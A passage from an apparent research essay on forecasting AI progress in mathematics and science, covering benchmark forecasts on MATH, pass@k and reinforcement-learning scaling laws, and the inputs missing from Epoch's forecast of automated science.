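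Minerva also wrote out its working before answering. When the largest GPT-2 model did this, its score fell from 6.9% to 5.3%, probably because an early mistake made the later steps wrong. A technique that harms a weak model can help a stronger one, and forecasters cannot see this from a trend measured only on weak models. Majority voting raised the 62-billion-parameter Minerva's score by 16 points without further training.

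The forecast was conditional on existing trends continuing, and Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that progress would need better algorithms, not just larger models. They were right that enlarging the models alone would be impractical. A straight line through the scores of PaLM, the general model behind Minerva, at 62 billion and 540 billion parameters reaches 40% only at more than 10^18 parameters. But it was wrong to read the estimate as a sign that 40% was far away.

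### How the professional forecasters did

Professional forecasters could allow for new methods, but they also expected slow progress. Jacob Steinhardt, who helped create MATH, funded a forecasting contest on the platform Hypermind in August 2021. The best score at the time was 6.9%, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022. Minerva's score of 50.3% was released on that date, as Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in*. The forecasters' error would have been much smaller if the result had come out a day later.

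Hypermind's software limited how wide a forecast could be, which may explain part of the miss. But Steinhardt had also hired Samotsvety, a group with a good record, whose software had no such limit. 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. In 2021, Steinhardt had been surprised that Hypermind's forecasters expected more than 50% by 2025.

A reader of Steinhardt's post suggested looking at how fast scores on other new benchmarks had risen. On LAMBADA, a test of word prediction, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. When researchers have tried only a few methods on a benchmark, a low score is weak evidence of what the next method will achieve.

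Steinhardt made his own forecast for 2023 by listing possible improvements and estimating how many points each would add. The actual result, from a version of GPT-4 fine-tuned on mathematics, was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution (*AI forecasting two years in*, 2023). He had foreseen most of the causes of the improvement but forgot that larger models would also train on more text. He did not rely on size alone, noting in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* that the largest Minerva was only seven points better than one about a ninth of its size.

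The 69.6% score was for models working without tools. According to a reader of Steinhardt's second post, GPT-4 reached 84.3% soon afterwards when it could write and run code. A score forecast therefore has to specify what help the model may use.

Superforecasters in the XPT tournament made a similar mistake. Their first forecasts for the 2024 score on MATH had a 95th percentile of 55%, barely above the score that Minerva reached that summer. They later raised these forecasts, but *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, still found that participants had underestimated progress on MATH, superforecasters most of all.

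### Scaling laws for pass@k

Newer methods fit a curve to the negative logarithm of the success rate, which works better than fitting the percentage directly. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right with probability q. It solves the problem with probability q^20, which is 1% when q is 0.80, 12% at 0.90, 36% at 0.95 and 82% at 0.99. The success rate stays near zero and then seems to jump. Its negative logarithm is 20 times the negative logarithm of q, so it falls more steadily, from 4.5 to 2.1, 1.0 and 0.2.

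Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues used this scale for GSM8K and MATH in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025). They tested eight sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at several points in training. For each model they sampled many answers to 128 problems from each benchmark and estimated pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is right. For example, if 2 of 10 sampled answers are right, the chance that three answers drawn from the ten are all wrong is 56/120, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

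They fitted

−ln(pass@k) = E₀(k) + C₀(k)/C^α(k)

where C is training compute and each constant depends on the number of attempts. E₀ sets a ceiling on the score, because unlimited compute would give a pass rate of e^(−E₀). The table adds these ceilings and the compute needed to halve the rest of the error.

| Benchmark | Attempts | E₀ | Implied ceiling | α | Compute to halve the reducible error |
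|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1 | about 2 | 14% | 0.12 | 310 times |
| GSM8K | 10,000 | 0 | 100% | 0.38 | 6 times |
| MATH | 10,000 | 0.45 | 64% | 0.58 | 3 times |

With more attempts per problem, the maximum achievable solve rate rises and extra compute helps more. On GSM8K, E₀ is close to zero by about 100 attempts. On MATH, it is still above zero after 10,000, which Schaeffer and colleagues attribute to the benchmark's difficulty. They suggest that MATH has a steeper exponent because it leaves more room for improvement, since models given 10,000 attempts already solve nearly all of the GSM8K problems.

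Guessing may account for some of the difference. Many GSM8K answers are small whole numbers, and a model that picks whole numbers at random between 1 and 1,000 will almost certainly hit the right one within 10,000 attempts. MATH answers include fractions and algebraic expressions, which are harder to guess. A high pass@k is useful in practice only if there is a way to identify the right answer among thousands of wrong ones.

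The ceilings are specific to Pythia and its training method. The law for a single attempt limits Pythia to at most 14% of GSM8K with any amount of compute, but the 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 23.8% after training on mathematical web pages. E₀ in these laws is therefore not a fixed property of a benchmark, just as 10^35 parameters was not a fixed requirement for reaching 40%.

### How far ahead the laws can predict

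To test their law, Schaeffer and colleagues predicted the scores of the model with the most training compute, a 12-billion-parameter Pythia trained with 2.16 × 10^22 FLOP, from models trained with less. For one attempt and for 100, the predictions on GSM8K became reliable only when the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. The error then settled at about 10% of −ln(pass@k). For 10,000 attempts, the fit needed models within a factor of about 30, and the relative error settled somewhere below 100%.

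These errors are on a logarithmic scale, so their size in percentage points depends on the score. If the true score is 2%, an error of 10% gives a prediction between 1.4% and 3.0%. If it is 50%, the prediction is between 47% and 54%. At a true score of 95%, even an error of 100% can give a prediction of 90%. Using 128 problems to estimate the score on the whole benchmark adds uncertainty of up to about four percentage points.

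Schaeffer and colleagues also tried a law with separate terms for parameters and training tokens, as in the Chinchilla formula. It fitted the existing models more closely but predicted the largest one no better overall. Its single-attempt floor on GSM8K was 3.87, which implies a ceiling of 2% instead of 14%. Two laws fitted to the same models can therefore give similar short-range predictions but limits that differ sevenfold, much as two fits of the Chinchilla data give different values of E.

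If developers always divide compute optimally between parameters and tokens, the law with separate terms for each reduces to the simpler one, by the same algebra as for the loss. But developers often train small models on far more text than is optimal, and Schaeffer and colleagues derived how much extra compute this takes. Suppose the exponents for parameters and tokens are 0.2 and 0.6. Halving the reducible error then takes about 100 times the compute if the developer divides it optimally, but eventually about 1,000 times if the developer keeps the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed.

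The main limitation for forecasting is the short range over which the laws were shown to hold. They extrapolated reliably up to a hundredfold in compute, on one family of old models. The Direct Approach, with its median judge and the 2022 coefficients, extrapolates about a millionfold beyond GPT-4's training compute.

### Why an average can follow a power law

The power laws for success describe an average over many problems. For an individual problem, the chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of attempts, which is much faster than any power law. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem at each attempt, the chance that the problem is still unsolved after k attempts is 0.9^k, which is 35% after 10 attempts and 0.003% after 100.

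But a benchmark mixes easy and hard problems. Suppose the chances of success, p, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

or 9% after 10 attempts and 1% after 100. The easy problems disappear quickly, and the average comes to depend on the few that the model almost never solves. More generally, if the density of problems near p = 0 varies as p^(b−1), the unsolved share falls roughly as k^(−b). The exponent therefore depends on how many very hard problems the benchmark contains.

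Training compute can have the same effect as extra attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on one attempt, it fails all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k. When p is small, this is close to e^(−pk), so doubling every p is equivalent to doubling the number of attempts. If the unsolved share of the benchmark falls as k^(−b), and p for each hard problem grows with training compute C as C^a, then the unsolved share falls as C^(−ab), even though the chance of failing each problem falls exponentially with k. This calculation is simplified, because training doesn't help with all problems equally. It also breaks down once the model has a fair chance at even the hardest problem, after which the unsolved share falls exponentially too.

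Loss, by contrast, can follow a power law on individual examples. Henighan and colleagues tracked the loss on 1,000 images and found that it followed a smooth power law with a floor for nearly every one. A quick check on passages of text showed the same pattern.

An average success rate is a poor predictor of whether a model will solve a particular hard problem. On a benchmark of two problems, a model might solve one half the time and the other once in 10,000 attempts. If training makes the model a hundred times more likely to solve the harder problem, its average score rises from 25.0% to 25.5%. A forecaster watching the average would hardly notice, but research consists largely of problems like the harder one.

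### Should a forecast go through the loss?

A forecaster can predict a model's loss from its compute and then its score from the loss, or predict the score directly from compute. Jakub Krajewski and others argued in December 2025 for predicting accuracy directly. The pass@k law based on compute also uses the direct method.

Predicting the loss first, and then solved problems from the loss, adds a second source of error, which grows with the length of the solution. An error of 0.01 nats per token in the predicted loss changes the predicted probability of a particular 200-token solution by a factor of e^2, or about seven. For mathematics and papers, estimates of the loss floor alone can differ by 0.01 nats per token.

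The loss is useful for prediction because it changes measurably even in models that solve nothing. Schaeffer and colleagues tested a version of this idea by predicting pass@k from the average probability that a model gives to each benchmark's reference solutions. On GSM8K, the constants of this law hardly changed even when the fit used only models with about 100,000 times less compute than the target. The laws based on compute, or on parameters and tokens, needed models within a factor of a few hundred of the target's compute.

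This stability is less useful than it appears. The law predicted the largest model's performance about as accurately as the other laws did. On MATH, its exponent was stable over only two orders of magnitude of compute, compared with three for the compute law. For a model that has not yet been trained, a forecaster must first predict the probability of the reference solutions, which brings back the second source of error.

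The direct route works poorly when every model in the fit scores close to zero, as the 10^35 forecast illustrates, because the scores provide almost no signal for fitting a curve. Allowing many attempts helps, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries has a measurable pass@1,000 while its single-attempt score still looks like zero. But someone has to check every attempt, so the method suits mathematics far better than laboratory science.

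### Does compressing papers predict mathematical ability?

Yuzhen Huang and others reported in 2024 that models' mathematics scores rise almost linearly with how well they compress mathematics papers from arXiv. Compression is another way to express loss, so a scaling law for loss on papers might also predict mathematical ability. The Direct Approach lacks this link between loss and ability.

However, the correlation is across existing models, which tend to improve in many ways at once. A developer with more compute and better data will usually produce a model that is better at both predicting papers and solving problems. The correlation therefore doesn't show that a model would solve more problems if only its prediction of papers improved.

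DeepSeekMath's comparison of training texts suggests that lower loss on scientific papers might not lead to more solved problems. Training the smaller model on arXiv papers barely changed its MATH score, while training it on mathematical web pages raised the score several-fold. Shao and colleagues didn't report the model's loss on papers, but so much training on papers almost certainly lowered it. A forecaster who had measured only that loss would probably have picked the wrong model as the better problem solver.

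Scores can also rise while compression stays the same. Majority voting raises them without changing the model, and reinforcement learning can raise them without improving how well the model predicts papers.

The linear trend also can't continue indefinitely, because scores can't exceed 100% and papers can't be compressed below their entropy, which nobody knows. The trend doesn't show which limit comes first, so we can't use it to estimate how capable a model would be if it predicted papers as well as possible.

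If developers keep the training recipe fixed and change only a model's size, its training loss is probably a sound guide to how many mathematics problems it will solve, at least when the problems resemble the training text. Henighan and colleagues found that models with the same training loss solved generated problems about equally well, whatever their size. But forecasts of automated science cover years in which developers will change the recipe many times, and the relationship may not hold across those changes.

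### Where mathematics benchmarks stand

MATH no longer distinguishes the best models. *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?* (Barnett, 2021) was a question for forecasters on the website Metaculus. The best score turned out to be 94.8%, up from 6.9% less than four years earlier.

In 2025, xAI's Grok 4 scored 88% on a harder test, a combination of recent contests for strong high-school students. The previous best models scored 85%. A year earlier, language models had solved only the easiest of these problems, according to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*.

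By 2026, forecasters were asking about research instead. In January, the blogger behind Planned Obsolescence predicted that AI systems would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After news that AI had proved dozens of specialised theorems, she decided that her prediction had already failed, but on a closer look she found the case more ambiguous (*Hurtling through 2026*, 2026). Research mathematics has no answer key or fixed set of problems, so there is no pass rate to plot against training compute.

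## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems

After pretraining a leading model to predict text, developers now train it on worked solutions and on problems whose answers a program can check. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) notes that DeepSeek spent 100,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, equal to 3.75% of the pretraining compute. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. These later stages can raise mathematics scores a great deal while adding almost nothing to D, the number of training tokens in the Chinchilla formula, so a law fitted on pretraining text alone no longer describes the finished model.

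### One problem, two kinds of training

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Math*, give an example of a hard training problem. The task is to find the function f for which

(f(x)f(y) − f(xy))/3 = x + y + 2

for all real numbers x and y. Setting y = 1 gives f(x)(f(1) − 1) = 3x + 9. Setting x = 1 as well gives f(1)(f(1) − 1) = 12, so f(1) is either 4 or −3. The value 4 leads to the answer, f(x) = x + 3, while −3 leads to a function that fails the original equation.

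In supervised fine-tuning, the model receives a problem and a written solution, and training makes each token of that solution more probable. The loss is the same cross-entropy as in pretraining, but computed only on the solution's tokens.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model receives only the problem and writes several attempts, say 16. A program extracts the final answer from each attempt and tests whether it equals x + 3. Khatri and colleagues used algebra software for this test, so 3 + x would also pass. GRPO, a widely used method that Shao and colleagues introduced with DeepSeekMath, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about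 −0.6. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the right attempts and lowers it for those in the wrong ones.

If all 16 attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts would produce a right answer in only about one of every 625 groups of 16 attempts. Reinforcement learning therefore depends on earlier training to make success reasonably likely.

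Neither method guarantees sound reasoning. The solution that Zeng and colleagues print for this problem, which came from their GPT-4 pipeline, reaches the right answer but contains a mistake. It discards f(1) = 1, which was never a candidate, and doesn't rule out −3. Fine-tuning on this solution would teach the model the faulty step, and an answer checker would reward an attempt that repeated the mistake but reached the right answer.

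### Fine-tuning on more solutions

Zeng and colleagues took 7-billion-parameter models with no extra pretraining on mathematical text and fine-tuned them on 2.5 million problems with solutions. They reported scores of 51.2% on MATH and 83.9% on GSM8K. Two years earlier, Minerva had solved 33.6% of MATH with 540 billion parameters and one answer per problem. These scores are now dated, but they show that a scaling law based on parameters and pretraining tokens can badly mispredict how fine-tuned models will score.

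Zeng and colleagues built their training set from MATH's 7,500 training problems and several other collections. GPT-4 reworded the problems, reversed some so that the solver had to work back from the answer to an unknown, and wrote new solutions. The first 2.1 million examples had normal difficulty. Scores began to level off as this set grew, so the team added 400,000 harder problems.

Zeng and colleagues concluded that gains from more fine-tuning data were far from exhausted. But if a curve levels off until someone changes the kind of problem, the number of examples alone cannot predict the score. They also found that simple ways of selecting "high-quality" examples could do worse than picking at random, because they could remove too many difficult problems. A fitted law would need some measure of the examples' difficulty and variety as well as their number.

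The models beat an early version of GPT-4 on MATH, but a version from November 2023 generated most of the solutions they were trained on. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether models trained this way can outperform the model that generated their training data.

The starting model also affects what fine-tuning achieves. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 finding by Biao Zhang and others that results after fine-tuning depended more on model size than on the amount of pretraining text. When Shen and colleagues gave 36 small chess-playing language models the same fine-tuning, models with a lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles afterwards. An exponential function of that loss explained 77% of the variation in puzzles solved at the first attempt and 89% of the variation in puzzles solved within 16 attempts.

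### Reinforcement learning and its ceiling

For reinforcement learning, Khatri and colleagues fitted the most thoroughly tested curve. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 mathematics problems and held out 1,000 more from the same collection. Every 100 training steps, the model answered each held-out problem 16 times. The share of right answers, R, followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, against the logarithm of compute:

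R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling the score would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The formula leaves out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when scores rise almost in a straight line.

In the longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and continued training to 100,000. They also tried the power law that pretraining researchers would normally use, R = A − D/C^B, where D is a constant.

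| Formula | Range fitted (GPU-hours) | Ceiling A |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1,500 to 50,000 | 64.5% |
| Sigmoid | 5,000 to 50,000 | 64.5% |
| Sigmoid | 0 to 100,000 | 65.5% |
| Power law | 1,500 to 50,000 | 100% |
| Power law | 5,000 to 50,000 | 74% |

The ceiling predicted at the halfway point was thus within one percentage point of the value fitted to the whole run. Ceilings from three repeat runs of a smaller experiment varied by up to ±1.5 points, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences below two points as noise. The power law did much worse, even though the sigmoid becomes a power law when C is far above C_mid. Applying the usual pretraining formula to this run would have led a forecaster to expect the model to solve every problem eventually.

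The fitted B for this run was 1.70. Near the ceiling, the remaining gap shrinks as C^(−B), so halving it takes 1.5 times the compute, whereas halving the reducible loss under the Harvard law for Proof-Pile-2 takes 20 times the compute. Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems therefore approaches its ceiling quickly, and ten times more compute would close 98% of the remaining gap. Further improvement would then require a different method, model or set of problems.

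Some of these changes have little to do with mathematics. One program writes the attempts and another does the training, and small numerical differences between them disrupt learning. Calculating the model's last layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in one comparison. Longer answers and larger batches also raised it. Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. The ceiling A, like the ceilings in the pass@k laws, is therefore not a property of the problems.

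The tests also cover a short range. The longest run used twice the compute used in the fit, and the run with Scout extrapolated from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours, a little less than threefold. Both measured progress on held-out problems from the training collection. Khatri and colleagues also saw a consistent trend on a separate contest, but in runs with small batches, scores on other benchmarks stopped improving while the held-out score was still rising.

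### Does the curve bend?

Most developers stop before the ceiling is visible. Some researchers then use a simpler law, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points:

R(C) = R₀ + B log(C/C_ref)

Here R₀ is the score at a chosen reference compute C_ref. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two laws in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps, fitted both curves, and then continued training to step 350, nearly twice the compute used by step 200. They repeated this with 5,000 coding problems added.

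Both laws fitted the first 200 steps with an average R² above 0.99. Afterwards, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run with coding problems flattened as the sigmoid predicted. A forecaster could hardly have foreseen this difference from the early fits. Cheng and colleagues also show mathematically that both laws approximate a simple model of how training shifts probability between strategies, but only over a limited range. Meta reported straight-line gains for its model Muse Spark in April 2026, according to the paper, but the line has to bend before it reaches 100%.

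Predictions were reliable on mathematics benchmarks and weaker on coding and planning. The evidence that a curve measured on mathematics applies to other tasks is poor, which limits its use in forecasting scientific progress. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports negligible gains outside mathematics after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Cheng and colleagues found that the same mathematics training changed the scores of Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 in opposite directions on many other tasks.

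Average scores can also rise while models solve fewer of the hardest problems. In Cheng and colleagues' study, reinforcement learning usually increased the number of mathematics problems that models solved at the first attempt but reduced the number they solved within 1,024 attempts. Qwen3 improved on both measures on BoxNet, a reasoning task at which it had rarely succeeded before the training. Its first-attempt score rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share it solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

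Cheng and colleagues compared the strategies in 16 answers to each of 240 questions, before and after training. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the later answers used a strategy missing from the earlier 16, although a larger sample might have included it. Reinforcement learning seems mostly to make a model favor methods it already uses. This helps average benchmark scores but could hurt research, where an unusual method may be the only one that works.

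### From pretraining loss to the final score

Khatri and colleagues fitted each curve to one starting model, so their law can't be used to predict what better pretraining would add. Shen and colleagues studied the effect of pretraining using chess, which takes little compute to learn and is easy to check. They pretrained language models on records of human games, fine-tuned them on puzzles with possible continuations written out before the answer, and then used reinforcement learning on more puzzles, giving a reward only if every move was right. They ran 36 combinations of model size and pretraining length, with models of 20 to 680 million parameters.

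Their law for the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt is

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

where L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C_RL the compute for reinforcement learning. C_ref is fixed at 10^20 FLOP, so f(L) is the score at that level and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in C_RL. The fitted functions have the forms

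f(L) = a + b e^(−cL)

g(N, T) = p + q log₁₀ T + s log₁₀ N

With the published coefficients, cutting the pretraining loss from 0.50 to 0.49 nats raises the predicted score on puzzles of medium difficulty from 24% to 27%. Using ten times more pretraining tokens also adds nearly two percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, while using ten times more parameters adds about one percentage point.

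Shen and colleagues checked the law by leaving out one run at a time. The typical error was 1.9 percentage points when they also predicted the pretraining loss, and 1.0 when they used the measured loss. When they left out all the 680-million-parameter models and predicted their results from smaller ones, the error grew to 4.8 points, even though the omitted models were only 3.4 times larger than the largest in the fit.

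The law has one advantage over the Direct Approach: it uses the total loss, which anyone can measure, rather than the distance to an unknown entropy. But predicting what unlimited pretraining would achieve still requires an estimate of that entropy, which is the floor on the loss. For chess games, the fitted floor is 0.412 nats, at which f gives a score of 68%. Shifting the floor by its stated uncertainty of 0.009 nats changes that score by seven or eight percentage points.

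The straight line in log C_RL is again only a local approximation, since most runs ended before their scores levelled off. Shen and colleagues could fit sigmoids for the 20-million-parameter model, with ceilings ranging from 12% to 47% across ten runs. Models with lower pretraining loss tended to have higher ceilings. This supports the idea that the ceiling in Khatri and colleagues' formula depends on pretraining, though the evidence comes from one very small model.

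The chess models also provide evidence on whether exponents depend on the training text. The Chinchilla formula fitted to game records has α = 0.40 and β = 0.68, so halving the reducible loss takes about 16 times the compute. That is slightly less than the 17 times for computer code in the Harvard fits, and it extends the pattern of steeper curves for formal material. But the chess models used a very different training recipe and very different tokens, with a vocabulary of only 81.

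All 36 runs used the same kind of games for pretraining. The relationship between loss and final score might not hold with different pretraining data, as DeepSeekMath's poor results with arXiv papers suggest.

### The test on mathematics

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter language model. They pretrained it on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from Nemotron-CC-Math, and saved 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens. They then trained each checkpoint with fine-tuning on about 860,000 worked solutions and reinforcement learning on 24,900 problems from GSM8K, MATH and a third collection. They evaluated the resulting models on 500 held-out problems and on the GSM8K and MATH tests.

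As in chess, versions with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after reinforcement learning, and the relationship became tighter as reinforcement learning continued. The gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens.

Shen and colleagues call this part a qualitative case study and describe it as early evidence, and the experiment can't support a much stronger claim. The 14 versions all come from one pretraining run at one model size. Loss fell as the number of training tokens rose, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Any measure that improves steadily during pretraining would have predicted the final scores about as well. Separating the effects of loss and token count would require models of different sizes that reached the same loss after different numbers of tokens, as in the chess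 experiment.

They also warn against treating the chess coefficients as predictions for language models. Chess needs no knowledge of the world, and the rewards they used gave no partial credit.

A forecaster could in principle use a scaling law for mathematical text to predict a larger model's loss, then convert that loss into a predicted score after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Nobody has tested this whole procedure on a large language model.

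### Research without an answer key

Measuring such curves requires grading a huge number of attempts quickly and accurately. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the first 200 steps required about 1.6 million graded answers (200 × 512 × 16). If a scientist spent an hour judging each one, the grading would take about 800 working years. Laboratory tests are slower still, because an experiment can take months to show whether an idea was good.

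Some research tasks have automatic checks. A program can verify a formal proof, time an algorithm or compare a prediction with measurements that the model hasn't seen. Researchers could fit curves for these tasks today. Generalising from them to other research tasks is difficult because reinforcement learning probably improves tasks with a clear test the most. There is no such test for choosing a question worth answering or deciding whether a surprising result is an error.

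Another model could judge the papers, and Khatri and colleagues list model-based checkers as a direction for future work. But when sound papers are rare, even occasional mistakes by the judge can make the training signal unreliable. Suppose 1% of a model's papers are sound, and the judge accepts all of those and 5% of the unsound ones. It then accepts about 6% of all papers, and about five out of six of those are unsound. Training would mainly reinforce whatever made the unsound papers convincing.

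The resulting curve might look smooth, but it would measure how well the model satisfies the judge. A slow human judge introduces the same weakness into the Direct Approach. Researchers could detect the problem by asking experts to grade a random sample of papers at several points in training. If about 30% of the papers are sound, a sample of 80 gives a standard error of roughly five percentage points. If the judge's scores kept rising while the experts' scores stayed flat, the curve would be useless for forecasting science.

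## What a forecast of automated science still lacks

Expert readers could also help measure how much of a machine-written paper a specialist must read to recognise it as machine-written, which is one of the most uncertain inputs to Epoch's forecast. Epoch polled its own staff for this number. In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett described measuring it as a tractable way to reduce the forecast's uncertainty. Other inputs are missing too, and even with all of them, the forecast would only predict how well a model imitates papers, not whether it can foresee experimental results.

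### How much an expert must read

Specialists could read real papers and a model's papers in the test that Barnett and Besiroglu proposed for volunteers. In the sequential test behind Epoch's method, the stopping point varies between readings by about three quarters of its average, so a hundred readings would estimate the average to within about 8%. Under the 2022 Chinchilla fit, an 8% error changes the required compute by a factor of about 1.6, whereas moving from the 15th to the 85th percentile of Epoch's poll changes it by a factor of about three billion. A real experiment would need many specialists because readers differ in skill, but it would still cost little compared with a training run.

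The experiment would also simplify the forecast, because the amount of text experts need to recognise a model's papers is inversely proportional to the model's reducible loss. If they need 400 tokens on average and a full paper has 5,600, the reducible loss must fall 14-fold before they need the full paper. This holds for any slowdown factor and any current reducible loss. Compute must then grow by a factor of 14^(1/c) along the compute-optimal line, where c is the compute exponent αβ/(α+β).

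| Scaling law | c | Increase in compute for a 14-fold longer text |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, 2022 fit | 0.155 | 25 million times |
| Chinchilla, 2024 refit | 0.178 | 2.7 million times |
| Harvard, FineWeb | 0.212 | 250,000 times |
| Harvard, Proof-Pile-2 | 0.233 | 80,000 times |
| Harvard, StarCoder | 0.244 | 50,000 times |

The 400 tokens are only an example, close to what Epoch's median slowdown factor implies for Chinchilla. The calculation assumes that experts miss the same share of the evidence in a better model's papers, which may be wrong if the remaining mistakes are subtler. Repeating the experiment with models of several sizes would test this, because the length of text that experts need should grow with compute as C^c if the assumption holds. The models should be base models, which have only learned to predict text, because further training as a chat assistant gives a model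 a recognisable style that has little to do with its competence.

Existing data on human readers come from a different task. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), 60 people guessed the next token in passages of web text and were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3. Even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice hardly helped. The seven people who each guessed more than 500 tokens scored between 26% and 32%. Unfamiliar tokens may explain part of the gap, which narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens.

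One critic of Barnett's post asked why a low loss should indicate human-level reasoning when people are probably worse than any GPT model at predicting tokens. The results support the critic's premise, but the Direct Approach compares a model with the text that people write, not with their guesses about other people's text, which they make without knowing what the author intends to say. The results do rule out a simpler method Barnett used in 2021, which extended a trend in perplexity to an estimate of "human-level" perplexity. Shlegeris and colleagues traced one such estimate, a perplexity of 12, to a curve fitted to weak models and extended far beyond them.

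In a second game, 54 people saw the true next token beside one written by GPT-2 and chose a probability for each. The scoring rewarded them for judging how likely each token was, not for identifying the one GPT-2 wrote, so the answers don't give a slowdown factor. The players were also reading web pages, while a forecast of automated science needs data from chemists reading chemistry texts.

### A law for each science

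Once experts have supplied the 14-fold target, the forecast depends mainly on c. The closest available value comes from Proof-Pile-2, whose papers are mostly in physics, mathematics and computer science. A forecast for biology or chemistry requires training models of several sizes from scratch on different amounts of text from that science.

Neuroscience comes fairly close to having a scaling law. In *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, Luo, Sun and Love (2024) trained models with 124, 355 and 774 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers published between 2002 and 2022. They measured how well the models predicted experimental results but did not fit a scaling law. They couldn't have separated the effects of model size and data, because all three models trained on the same text. The corpus is also small for these models. At 20 tokens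 per parameter, 1.3 billion tokens suit a model with 65 million parameters, about half the size of their smallest.

A team could pool the papers of a whole science and fit a scaling law for that science from about eight models, using the translation method of Brandfonbrener and colleagues. The team would have to clean every science's papers in the same way, because Ardalani and colleagues found that filtering alone changes the exponents.

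If biology papers had FineWeb's exponents, the 14-fold target would take three times as much compute as under the Proof-Pile-2 law. If they scaled like the slowest of Ardalani and colleagues' filtered datasets, it would take about 40,000 times as much. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* reports that training compute grows by a factor of four to five each year. At that rate, the first difference amounts to less than a year of growth and the second to about seven years.

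### Whole papers, and papers the model has not seen

The law should also describe complete papers. Brandfonbrener and colleagues used a context window of 512 tokens, and the largest sample of new mathematics papers in Barnett's transfer experiment had 1,100. A better experiment would train models with a context window long enough for a whole paper and record the loss at every position.

Suppose a model's papers contain contradictions between distant pages that give a careful reader 20 nats of evidence per paper. Over 5,600 tokens, that is 0.0036 nats per token, which exceeds the limit for all of the model's errors combined when the judge is 10 times slower than ideal. A scaling law fitted on short fragments would not capture these contradictions, so a forecast based on it would give too early a date.

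The test papers must also be newer than the training text. A model may have read an older paper, or a review that reports its findings, which would make its loss misleadingly low. Researchers could score one model on papers from each successive month after its training data ends, to see how fast the loss rises as a field moves on. If it rose by 0.01 nats per token a year, the increase would exceed the 0.017 that Epoch's median judge allows within two years. A larger model trained on the same old text might do no better. Developers would then have to keep training on recent papers, so the compute requirement would recur.

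### Fits at frontier scale

The largest Harvard models took 10^21 FLOP to train. Liu's figure for GPT-4 is 20,000 times higher, and later models have used more. Frontier developers fit scaling curves to plan their training runs but keep the coefficients private, so outsiders can't check whether the loss on scientific papers still falls at the rate measured in small models.

If the curve bent slightly at large scale, so that c were 0.20 instead of 0.233, reaching the 14-fold target would take about 540,000 times the compute instead of 80,000 times.

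A developer could settle much of this by publishing its base models' scores on new papers, in bits per byte, along with their relative training compute. It would not have to reveal its architecture or training data. Results from even one developer's series of models would extend the published evidence by several orders of magnitude.

### What papers leave out

The published scaling laws come from models trained mostly on finished documents. Scientists also produce notebooks, abandoned drafts, failed experiments and reviews, most of which never appear in a paper. Reviews are the easiest to collect because some machine-learning conferences publish them, including reviews of rejected papers.

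Even a perfect model of the literature can predict experimental results badly if the literature leaves out failures. Suppose 20% of experiments work, and scientists publish 90% of the successes but only 10% of the failures. Of every 100 experiments, 18 successes and 8 failures are published, so 69% of the published experiments worked. A model with the lowest possible loss on these papers would predict success 69% of the time, when the true rate is 20%, so it would be a poor guide to which experiment to run. Training it on more papers of the same kind would not correct the error.

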